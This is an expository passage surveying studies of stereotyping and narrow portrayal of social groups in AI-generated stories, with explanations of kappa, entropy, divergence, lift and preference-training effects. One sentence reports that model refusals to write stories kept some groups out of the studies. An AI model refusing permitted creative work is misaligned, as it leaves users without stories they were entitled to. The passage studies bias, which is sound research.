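Raw agreement can mislead when a theme is nearly universal. Suppose that two readers each find ancestry in 90 per cent of the stories about Black women. Even if they handed out their labels at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

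κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two readers agreed on 91 per cent of the stories, kappa would be only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Bonil and colleagues have promised to release the stories once a journal accepts their article, so others could try this.

### What readers make of it

Even if analysts agreed perfectly, they would establish only what the stories offer readers. Roger Fowler, one of the founders of critical linguistics, admitted that in much of this work "the reader simply is not theorized", and Stubbs adds that critical analysts seldom study audiences, although media researchers often do. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) analyses essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and acknowledges that the method cannot show whether readers are persuaded by the essays,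 resist them or reinterpret them.

A pupil who receives the story about Ana might read "their racial superiority" as the attackers' delusion, not notice the phrase, or cross it out and write something better. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the pupil.

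## Measuring how narrowly a named group is portrayed

When a group is portrayed narrowly, the stories about it are much alike. Many studies that people cite as evidence of narrowness instead measured how much the stories about one group differ from those about another. Bonil and colleagues' classifiers had the same limitation.

Suppose a model writes stories about only two topics, struggle and fresh starts. In this invented example, 70 per cent of its stories about Black women are about struggle and 30 per cent are about fresh starts, while the shares are reversed for white women. The two sets of stories differ, but neither is narrower, because each has a 70/30 split between the two topics.

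Entropy is a measure of variety. If *p*ₜ is the share of a group's stories that are about topic *t*, the group's entropy is

*H*(*P*) = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Entropy is 0 bits when every story has the same topic and 1 bit when the stories are split equally between two topics. Both groups in the example have an entropy of about 0.88 bits.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a measure of difference. To calculate it, a researcher averages the two groups' topic shares, finds the entropy of that average, and subtracts the mean of the groups' own entropies:

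JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*) / 2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)) / 2

The average of 70/30 and 30/70 is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 1 − 0.88, or about 0.12 bits. It would be 0 if the groups had identical shares and 1 if they had no topic in common. The table has two more invented cases.

| Black women: struggle / fresh starts | White women: struggle / fresh starts | Divergence (bits) | Entropy, Black women (bits) | Entropy, white women (bits) |
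|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 95 / 5 | 50 / 50 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1 |

When both groups have shares of 95/5, both portrayals are narrow but the divergence is zero. If only Black women's stories are that lopsided, the divergence rises to 0.21, but a reader couldn't tell from that number alone which group's stories were narrow.

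### Words and traits that set a group apart

A simple way to find differences in how groups are portrayed is to look for words that are unusually common in texts about one group. *Marked Personas* introduced a version of this method based on markedness, using 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for 15 combinations of race and gender. The researchers compared the descriptions of Asian women with those of white people and with those of men, and kept only the words that were significantly more common than in both. These included "petite", "delicate" and "silky". The words typical of nonbinary people included "identity", "norms" and "expectations", while those typical of white people were mostly about colouring, such as "blonde" and "freckles".

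A word can be distinctive without being frequent. If a fifth of the descriptions of Asian women contained "petite" and hardly any descriptions of other groups did, the test would pick it out, even if the remaining four-fifths had little in common. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) nevertheless presents such word lists as evidence that models describe some groups too uniformly, and *Marked Personas* itself concludes that the patterns homogenise these groups. The lists make that plausible, but they compare groups with one another and do not measure how alike one group's descriptions are.

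Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, looked for phrases instead of single words. They had Llama 3.3 write pairs of Spanish stories from prompts that differed in one detail. In one pair the heroine, who happens to be another Ana, has a work meeting and is either blind or wears glasses. The researchers treated phrases with the same root words as one phrase, so "faced obstacles" and "obstacles she had faced" counted together. They then scored each phrase *w*:

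score(*w*) = log [*P*(*w* | disability stories) / *P*(*w* | control stories)]

A score of zero means the phrase was equally common in both sets. Before ranking passages by their phrases' scores, the researchers set aside terms that ought to differ between the sets, such as "cane" and "sign language". Phrases about becoming an inspiration scored 1.57, which means they were nearly five times as common in the disability stories if the logarithms are natural. Phrases about sharing laughter scored −0.97, so they were more common in the control stories.

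In a high-scoring passage, Ana shows that anyone can overcome obstacles and reach their goals, and her story inspires many people. In a low-scoring one, Juan stops to enjoy the view in a park, then continues along the path in his wheelchair past families and couples. Llama 3.3 can therefore write about a disabled man doing something ordinary. The study is a proof of concept with a single model, and it does not report how many of the stories were like Juan's.

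Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, counted characters' traits on a much larger scale. They collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as being non-binary or having a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The researchers used three language models to extract the character's other traits from the finished story, including job, education and religion. They then calculated the lift of each pair of traits:

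lift(*a*, *b*) = *P*(*b* | *a*) / *P*(*b*)

Le Jeune and colleagues report a lift of 2.9 between non-binary characters and work in the arts, meaning that non-binary characters worked in the arts 2.9 times as often as characters overall. They found this association in all 23 models. When they pooled the languages, 784 associations were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated how much each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and 118 associations reached the researchers' threshold for harm.

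Every model produced at least 20 of these harmful associations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Such models answer nearly every question correctly on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so recognising a stereotype in a question evidently doesn't prevent a model from writing one. More capable models did no better than weaker ones. When Le Jeune and colleagues analysed the languages separately, roughly half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two of them, so a study in one language can miss many. In English, for instance, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated.

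Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the trait's overall share. About 60 per cent of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, so the lift for "woman" cannot exceed about 1.7. Even if that model gave some job only to women, a lift threshold of 2 would probably not flag it.

A high lift can also occur with a small share. In 12 models, characters in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish, with a lift of 8.8, which repeats an old antisemitic stereotype. If 2 per cent of all characters were Jewish, more than four-fifths of these characters would still not be. The association is objectionable even at that level, but it isn't the only portrayal.

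### Queer characters in everyday settings

Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2026), in *Unequal Voices*, asked whether models discuss a narrower set of topics when they portray queer people. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. Their prompts covered five everyday settings: housing, medical appointments, conversations with friends, letters of recommendation and work. Each prompt specified a queer identity, such as "gay man" or "trans woman", a marked non-queer identity, such as "straight man" or "cis woman" ("cis" means not transgender), or an unmarked identity ("man", "woman" or "person"). They collected 18,600 responses per model in each setting.

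In one prompt, a friend asks about holiday plans. Gemma, playing a cis man, described considering a small gathering with his ageing parents. Playing a gay man, it described an aunt who had asked at Christmas whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". The researchers are concerned about how often the queer characters' answers bring up being queer, though they see nothing wrong with either answer by itself.

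They first removed identity terms from the responses and trained a classifier to guess each response's group. In Gemma's conversations with friends, the classifier's recall, or the share of a group's responses it identified correctly, was 94 per cent for queer responses, 83 per cent for marked non-queer ones and 76 per cent for unmarked ones. Queer responses had the highest recall in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. The exceptions were Llama's medical conversations, where marked non-queer responses had equal recall, and Qwen's recommendation letters, where unmarked responses had higher recall.

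These figures may exaggerate the difference. The researchers used 20 queer identity phrases, nine marked non-queer ones and only three unmarked ones, so most responses were about queer people. If the classifier was trained on these unequal groups without rebalancing, it would tend to label ambiguous responses "queer", which raises recall for that group and lowers it for the others. The gpt-oss-120b results for the housing setting fit this explanation, with recall of 85 per cent for queer responses, 38 for marked non-queer ones and 33 for unmarked ones.

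Ghosal and colleagues compared subject matter by sorting the responses in each setting into topics with a topic model and calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence between groups, which they call topic divergence. Queer responses differed significantly from those for both other groups in every model and setting. But with so many responses, even a small divergence can be statistically significant. The scores also can't be compared between settings, because each setting has its own topics.

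Conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or medical transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of complaints. The researchers compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask transgender patients about their gender or transition when the patients came in for an unrelated problem.

Recommendation letters were different because the responses for all three groups shared many topics. Yet Gemma's letters produced its widest gaps in recall, with 92 per cent for queer students against 67 and 62 for the others. Words typical of the queer students' letters included "resilience" and "navigating". A classifier can evidently use a few telltale words to separate texts on mostly the same topics.

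The researchers also asked people. They took 204 responses each from Gemma and Llama, all from the conversations with friends, and hid the identity terms. Three LGBTQ+ annotators judged whether the person in each text was queer. Some texts contain no clue, so annotators can only guess. To allow for this, the researchers modelled the probability that *k* of the three would judge a queer text to be queer as

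*P*(*k*) = C(3, *k*) [(1 − *p*) θᵏ (1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ + *p* × 0.5³]

Here C(3, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* annotators from three, *p* is the share of texts with no clue, and θ is the chance that an annotator recognises a text that has one. The researchers estimated θ at almost 1 for both models. Clear signs of queerness appeared in 74 per cent of Llama's queer responses but only 38 per cent of Gemma's, so most of Gemma's queer characters said nothing that clearly marked them as queer. The estimates for non-queer texts were less stable and depended partly on how the researchers counted undecided annotators.

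These results are good evidence that the models write differently about queer people. They are weaker evidence of a "narrow and limited set of narratives", which is how Ghosal and colleagues define narrow representation, because neither recall nor topic divergence measures variety. The researchers could have measured it by calculating the entropy of each group's topic shares, which they already had. A fair comparison would also need the same number of identity phrases for each group, because 20 phrases may well produce more variety than three.

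### How alike one group's texts are

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) directly measured how much a model's texts about a group vary. Social psychologists have found that people tend to see members of lower-status groups as more alike than members of higher-status groups. To test whether a model does something similar, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for texts of about 30 words on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They used 13 formats, including stories and biographies, and collected 500 texts for each prompt.

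The researchers used an encoder to turn each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. In one of the most similar pairs about African American men, both texts began "In a world divided by prejudice" and went on to describe a compassionate hero who inspires others to rise above it.

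Pairs of texts about African Americans were more alike than pairs about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These differences are modest. If the scores follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 60 per cent of the time. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations.

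Lee and colleagues report very small margins of error, but these are too small. Their analysis covers almost 13 million pairs made from 52,000 texts, and each text appears in 499 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The racial differences also held up under six other ways of encoding the texts, which is more reassuring than the reported margins. The gender difference did not always hold up, because its direction among Asian and White Americans depended on the encoder.

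Texts about minorities mentioned hardship more often, but topic did not fully explain their similarity. They were still more alike when the researchers compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things. Part of the similarity may therefore lie in phrasing or sentence structure, which the encoder also picks up. This makes the result harder to apply to Emily and the first Ana. Someone who worries about which lives people can picture for a group cares mainly about plot, and 30 words leave little room for it.

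The study used a single model from 2023. *StereoTales* and *Unequal Voices* cover much newer models, but they measure how portrayals differ between groups, so they don't test the study's finding about variety.

### When the prompt names an identity

A user who asks for a story about a gay man, instead of just a man, may seem to want his being gay to matter. A request for a story about a Black woman may likewise seem to invite a story about race. The philosopher Paul Grice described this expectation of relevance in ordinary conversation. *Marked Personas* applies this idea to the models' own words. If a model describes only women as independent, its output implies that independence in a woman is worth remarking on.

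"Straight man" is as deliberate a choice of words as "gay man", so the marked non-queer prompts can test whether relevance alone explains why gay characters dwell on being gay. If it did, straight characters would dwell on being straight about as often, but Ghosal and colleagues found that they did not. Naming an identity does seem to have some effect on its own. In Gemma's housing conversations, discrimination over gender and orientation was a more common topic for marked non-queer people than for unmarked ones. But the queer responses still differed from the marked non-queer ones in every setting.

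Naming the default group in a control prompt causes its own problems, because people rarely name it. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether sentences were positive, neutral or negative, changing only the race that each sentence mentioned. Many of the models misjudged harmless sentences as negative more often when they contained the word "White". The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility to white people. They suspect that the word itself causes the errors, because writers usually leave whiteness unstated. One of their templates praises "a splendid show of" a group's heritage, and a human reader might also be uneasy if the group named were "White".

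"Cis man" is a similarly unusual phrase that people mostly use when discussing gender. This should draw a model's answers towards gender, which makes it more revealing that Gemma's cis man talked about his parents.

The effect is harder to predict in Lee and colleagues' study. They argue that naming White Americans should make the texts about them more uniform, in which case the true gap is larger than the one they measured. But a model that has seen few descriptions of "a White American man" might have no settled way of writing one, and so produce more varied texts. A third set of prompts, about "an American man", would help decide between these explanations.

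The blind Ana's counterpart wears glasses, which is a less relevant detail because blindness affects how someone follows a presentation and glasses hardly do. This difference in relevance could explain why Ana uses a screen reader in her meeting, but it does less to explain why she becomes an inspiration to many by the end of it.

Researchers can avoid the problem by not naming a group in the prompt and counting who appears in the output. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) did this for men and women in children's stories in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*.

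### When the pattern matches real life

Queer people do face discrimination, and some have an aunt like the one in Gemma's answer, so the stories might simply be realistic. Ghosal and colleagues accept this up to a point. If the prompt were about discrimination, they would expect more stories about workplace discrimination for queer characters. But they argue that in neutral settings the topics should be much the same for everyone, except where people's lives are documented to differ.

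That exception may be larger than it sounds, since family holidays may well be more awkward for gay men on average. But a realistic model would give such answers only some of the time. If a third of gay men had a tactless relative (an invented figure), the model would not mention one in most of its answers about Christmas. Llama's queer characters were clearly identifiable as queer in about three-quarters of conversations about topics such as jobs, holidays and family. To judge whether that is too many, researchers would need to know how often queer people mention being queer when friends ask them the same questions, and *Unequal Voices* does not include that comparison.

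*Marked Personas* makes a more useful comparison, between the models' descriptions and ones people wrote in an earlier study. In that study, Black and white Americans described themselves and then imagined themselves as the other race. The models used words from lists of racial stereotypes more often than people did, but they used fewer different ones, keeping to those that sound neutral or complimentary, such as "tall" and "athletic". This suggests that the models narrowed the range, at least for these words.

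However, the word lists measure stereotyping only crudely. GPT-3.5's white characters had more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black characters did, partly because it also described white men as tall and athletic. The earlier study also found the most stereotypes in texts by people imagining themselves as Black, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on which human texts researchers choose. Ana's story might resemble what other people write about Black women far more than what Black women write about themselves.

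Le Jeune and colleagues had their panel rate realism and harm separately, and they say that even an accurate pattern can be harmful. For example, people with low incomes tend to have less schooling, but a model that keeps writing poor characters as uneducated may still reinforce contempt for the poor. The panel did not raise the same objection to stories in which old people were retired.

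## Groups left out, given minor roles or given the same plot

A group has to appear in stories before anyone can measure how narrowly they portray it. The refusals that Devinney and colleagues counted kept some groups out, because a model that declines to write a story produces no portrayal. Groups can also be left out less visibly, when a user doesn't specify a character's identity and the model chooses one.

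### Missing female animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, studied this with talking animals. They gave six models the start of a story, in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and arrives there, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the models' temperature setting, and collected 23,800 stories. A program then found the pronouns that referred to the animal.

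Only 2 per cent of the animals were called "she", while 41 per cent were called "he". The other 57 per cent were called "it" or, less often, had no pronoun. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female, and more than half of all the female animals were cats.

In an earlier survey by *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, 1,327 people completed almost the same story and made 13 per cent of the animals female. Finkley and colleagues describe this as six times the models' rate. That overstates the gap a little, because all of the people's animals went to the river and only some of the models' animals did. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of the animals were female, so people wrote female animals nearly five times as often.

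| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

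Walsh, the senior author, told the University of Washington (2026) that developers may be using neutral wording to avoid gender bias when a character's gender is unclear, "but in doing so, they've basically erased female animal characters." This explanation is a hypothesis, since most of the companies do not disclose how they train their models.

The results for cats and birds fit fairly well with the idea that neutral wording replaced "she" more often than "he". In Walsh's earlier survey of 300 popular children's books, most common animals were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. The models used neutral wording most often for cats (82 per cent of stories) and birds (96 per cent). However, people also wrote most of their birds without a gender.

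The differences between models fit the hypothesis less well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral wording less than people did, yet fewer than 2 per cent of their animals were female. Olmo used neutral wording most, but when it gave animals a gender, it made them female almost as often as people did. Neutral wording can therefore explain most of the shortage of female animals in Olmo's writing, whereas GPT-5.1 mainly made its animals male.

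Female characters are less scarce among humans than among animals. Women were the majority of GPT-5.4's main characters in the stories Le Jeune and colleagues collected, although about 60 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's were men. Finkley and colleagues had expected developers to pay less attention to animals than to doctors and flight attendants. Judging by pronouns, non-binary characters were rarer still. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice, compared with about 3 per cent of the people's stories.

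### Who gives help and who needs it

A group can appear often and still get only minor roles. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five 2023 language models. The prompts described "American" characters at school, at work or in their personal lives, without mentioning race, gender or sexual orientation. Half the prompts involved no difference in power, as with two romantic partners on a date. The other half paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

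The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "sister", and race from first names. Their main source was Florida's voter records, in which 27 million people state their race. The probability that a name indicates a given race is

ℓ(race | name) = *p*(name, race) / *p*(name)

About 75 per cent of the Sarahs in the voter records are white, so each Sarah in a story counts as roughly three-quarters of a white character, with the remaining quarter going to other groups. Averaging these fractions over all characters gives each group's share. The records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated these from names on Wikipedia.

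They then calculated a representation ratio from the stories without a power difference:

*R*(representation) = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

White characters appeared more often than their share of the population would suggest, with median ratios of about 1.25 to 1.34 depending on the setting. Middle Eastern and North African characters in workplace stories had the lowest median of any racial group, at 0.22, or about a fifth of their population share. The ratio was slightly above 1 for women and about 0.1 for non-binary people.

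For the stories with a power difference, the researchers used a subordination ratio:

*R*(subordination) = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often in the weaker role. In the school stories, the models named the struggling student Maria 13,580 times and the star student Maria 364 times, a ratio of about 37. They named the struggling student Sarah 5,939 times and the star student Sarah 10,925 times, a ratio of about 0.5. When the prompt asked only for successful students, Maria appeared 550 times and Sarah 11,699 times. The models could evidently write about Maria, but they mostly did so when the prompt called for a struggling student.

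One exception to the pattern was Google's PaLM 2, which often named its star student Amari, a name that belongs mostly to Black people in the voter records. The direction of the most extreme ratios is much more reliable than their size. According to Shieh and colleagues, Claude cast "Juan" as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once, so a second star student named Juan would have halved the ratio.

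Names are weak evidence of race. If a story describes Sarah as Black, the method still counts her as mostly white. The method is especially poor at detecting small groups. Shieh and colleagues found almost no names with more than a 10 per cent chance of indicating an American Indian or Alaska Native person, and they treat this as evidence of omission. But a Navajo character called John would not add to that count, because nearly all the Johns in Florida belong to other groups. Their separate search for the names of Native nations is better evidence, since most of those names never appeared in the stories.

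The comparison between roles is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the exact racial probability assigned to the name Maria. She needs help far more often than she gives it. Some stories also state her background. In one by Claude 2.0, John is the star of his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and is struggling with Spanish, her native language.

### Americans and everyone else

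The prompt for John's story asked for "an American star student" and gave no nationality for the struggling one, which might lead a model to make the struggling student foreign. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, starting with the same 500,000 stories.

A search for characters whom the stories linked to another country found 8,919 in subordinate roles and 145 in dominant ones, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Italy accounted for 42 per cent of the references in dominant roles, and all but two of those stories were about teaching someone to cook Italian food. None of the dominant characters had an African nationality. In the stories without a power difference, foreign countries usually came up in connection with food, languages or holidays, and only 210 stories linked a character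 to a foreign country.

Nguyen and colleagues also used entropy to measure how varied each nationality's roles were. The prompts offered 150 possible roles, so the maximum was log₂ 150, or 7.23 bits. They grouped countries with similar patterns and calculated the entropy of each group:

- India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine had 2.75 bits. In 59 per cent of cases, the character was a new employee whom an American software developer mentored.
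- A group including Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria had 2.90 bits, and 58 per cent of its characters were patients of an American doctor.
- A group including France, Italy, Japan and Brazil had 4.27 bits, and its characters were often friends or romantic partners.
- A group including Mexico, China and Venezuela had the most variety, at 4.66 bits, though more than a quarter of its characters were struggling in a foreign-language or English class.

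This is more direct evidence of narrowness than a difference between groups would be. However, it measures variety in roles, not plots, and the researchers pooled 14 countries for the French and Italian group, which tends to produce more variety than pooling four.

To test the effect of the word "American", the researchers gave the dominant role, such as a star student, to someone from each of 195 countries. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 1,500 stories per country, 292,500 in all. Only 172 included a character from a different country, always in the subordinate role. Prompts about people from the United States produced 21 of these stories, while the other countries averaged fewer than one each. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply favouring whichever country the user named, and that a US setting made the pattern worse.

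The United States has many immigrants, which might explain why more foreigners appear in stories set there, but not why all of them need help.

The researchers also argue that the change of model explains little of the drop in numbers, because 1.4 per cent of the US stories in the second study had a subordinate foreigner, close to 1.8 per cent in the first. But the 1.8 per cent is a share of all 500,000 stories, half of which had no subordinate role. Among the other half, the figure is about 3.6 per cent. GPT-4.1 Nano therefore wrote such characters less than half as often as the older models, and some of the improvement may be due to the model. This does not affect the comparison between countries within the second study.

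Some differences remained even when people from developing countries had the leading role. Phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of their stories, while "final exam" was typical of stories about people from richer countries. Details like mango trees are harmless, but one story has Karim selling insurance in Kabul, where insurance is "a foreign concept to many". Karim is competent and kind, but the story portrays the place where he works as backward.

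### One plot for 236 countries

A heroine may be the main character of a story but have little choice about what happens in it. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They did the same for other nationalities, collecting 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories.

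In the typical American story, a woman returns from a stressful job in the city to her small home town, which is losing its young people or is threatened by a developer. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays on, perhaps as an artist. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the heroine holds a festival and teaches them traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a girl usually meets a forest spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she organises the villagers. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories had the title "The Whispering Pines".

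Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Norway, did not find these stories very Norwegian. The heroine is often called Freya, a name that is rare in Norway today, and forests of towering pines don't usually grow beside fjords. The best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, defeats his opponents by cunning, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

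The plot also appears in stories where it hardly fits. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, and eventually a peace agreement lets them go home. In some of the Israeli stories, the opponent is a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels.

Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for four nationalities and sampled many others, so they can't say exactly how many of the 11,800 follow the plot. They also acknowledge that their prompt might have caused some of the similarity. A request for "a Norwegian story" makes nationality the subject, and tradition is an obvious way to write about it.

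Their American heroine closely resembles Emily, who gave up her office job for painting, and the concern with heritage recalls Ana's ancestors. Some plot elements that seem specific to white women or Black women may therefore be common in these models' stories more generally. The stories come from different models and prompts, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### Removing the local names

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, tested for a shared template on a larger scale. They asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities, and collected 120,625 stories from each model. They then scored how closely each word *w* was associated with each nationality *c*, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

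NPMI(*w*, *c*) = log [*p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*))] / −log *p*(*w*, *c*)

The fraction inside the square brackets is the lift, which Le Jeune and colleagues used for pairs of traits. Dividing by −log *p*(*w*, *c*) keeps the score between −1 and 1. High-scoring words included "cricket" for India and "baseball" for the United States.

A classifier could identify the nationality of GPT-4o mini's stories almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. The researchers then replaced each of the highest-scoring words with the same blank marker. Once they had replaced the top 11 per cent of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, the figure was between 9 and 17 per cent.

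This suggests that most of the local detail lies in a limited set of words, but it doesn't show that the plots are identical. The percentages are shares of distinct words, and 11 per cent of a large vocabulary may include many words that matter to a plot. Bhatt and colleagues also trained the classifier on complete stories before testing it on masked ones. It may have learned to rely on names and sports, so it could have failed without them even if other differences remained. A classifier trained on masked stories would be a stricter test.

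The researchers therefore also compared the text that was left. They listed every four-word sequence in each story and calculated the Jaccard similarity of pairs of stories on the same topic:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The similarity between two stories is the number of sequences that both contain, divided by the number that either contains. For GPT-4o mini's stories about different nationalities, masking the local words raised the average similarity from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent. Masking the same number of random words produced less similarity, so the blanks alone do not explain the increase. But stories about the same nationality were still somewhat more alike, at 2.5 per cent, so some national differences survived the masking.

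The overlap is also small in absolute terms, and some repeated phrases, such as "there lived a young boy named", are stock openings that could begin almost any children's story. The masking results and Rettberg and Wigers's close reading therefore give the strongest evidence for a shared plot when combined, since the masking covers many more stories and the close reading deals with what happens in them.

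### Three Indian traditions

Models might write more distinctive stories if users named a particular tradition instead of asking for an "Indian" or "Norwegian" story. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, tried this with the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore used an encoder to compare 54 texts produced by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with 42 authentic passages in English translation.

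Both models responded to the tradition that the user named, since their texts were on average closer to that tradition's passages than to passages from the other traditions. For example, Claude's Tamil texts had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the Tamil passages and 0.41 with the rest. Rathore still describes the result as partial homogenisation, because each model's average texts for different traditions had similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 with one another.

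It is hard to tell whether those figures are high, because Rathore does not report how similar the authentic traditions are to each other by the same measure, and averaging several texts tends to remove the details that make each one distinctive. The study is also small and has no significance tests.

Texts generated from Hindi, Tamil or Bengali prompts were less similar to the authentic passages than texts generated from English prompts. For the Bengali tales, similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.39. But the authentic passages were in English, and Rathore notes that the encoder was trained mainly on English and other widely used languages. The fall may reflect the difference in language more than any loss of tradition.

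### A stock plot or a shared plot

If a model nearly always writes Black women as heirs of a struggle and white women as seekers, each group has its own stock plot, and a reader can guess a heroine's race from her story. A model can also give different groups the same plot. If Ghanaian and Norwegian heroines both save their villages with a festival, a measure of difference between groups would miss the repetition, because the plot doesn't vary with nationality.

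Bonil and colleagues call for both equivalent texts and a variety of plots, and a model could improve on the first without improving on the second. If it sent every heroine home to organise a festival, its texts would be equivalent, but no group would be shown living a wider range of lives.

The two patterns also limit people differently. A stock plot ties a trait to one group, so it can suggest that Black women are fighters by nature. A plot shared across groups is less likely to essentialise anyone, because readers have no reason to think festivals are peculiarly Norwegian if stories about Ghanaians include them too. But a Norwegian pupil who wants a story about a heroine who leaves her village for good will still have trouble getting it, and the fjords may make the story she does get seem local.

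Some groups may lose more than others when a model gives them all the same plot. Rettberg and Wigers compare that plot to the films of Hallmark, an American company known for sentimental romances. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films found that in 40 per cent of them the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up. If the plot comes from such films, it is familiar to Americans but imported for Norwegians. A sample of recent Norwegian short stories would be a better guide to what the model leaves out than the Askeladden folktales, because Norwegians today also write crime novels and family dramas.

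A model can also give a group the same plot as everyone else and still portray it differently. The Palestinian heroines organise festivals like the others, but they also "stand firm" and "stand together" far more often than heroines elsewhere. In the Norwegian stories, the word "stand" is mostly used literally.

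## How training makes a common portrayal dominant

Pretraining makes a model write a given plot about as often as people have written it. Post-training then changes how often the model writes each plot, and it can turn one that people wrote half the time into one that the model writes nearly all the time. This can happen even if nobody involved in the training prefers that plot.

### Where the first odds come from

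Suppose, with invented figures, that a training dataset contains 100 stories that introduce the heroine as a Black woman. In 50 of them she struggles against injustice, in 30 she looks after her family, and in 20 she starts a new life. Pretraining penalizes a model least, on average, when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A well-trained base model should therefore write about struggle roughly half the time when it continues the words "a story about a Black woman".

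Only texts that mention the heroine's race contribute to those odds. A novel about an accountant whose race is never stated doesn't affect the odds of what follows the words "a Black woman", even if the novelist pictured the accountant as Black. Writers are more likely to mention race when the story concerns it, so struggle may be more common after those words than in all fiction about Black women. This is a guess based on how people use marked terms, not a measured result.

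### How preference training shifts the odds

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers. Preference training follows. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers often train a reward model to predict these choices as a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, but subtract a penalty for moving too far from where it started. For an answer *y*, the ideal result of this trade-off is

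*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

Here *p*₀ is the starting model's probability, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

If every plot earns the same reward, the shares stay at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If the struggle plot scores 0.1 higher than the others and β is 0.05, its share is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, before rescaling, and the shares become 88, 7 and 5 per cent. With β at 0.5, the same advantage would move them only to 55, 27 and 18 per cent.

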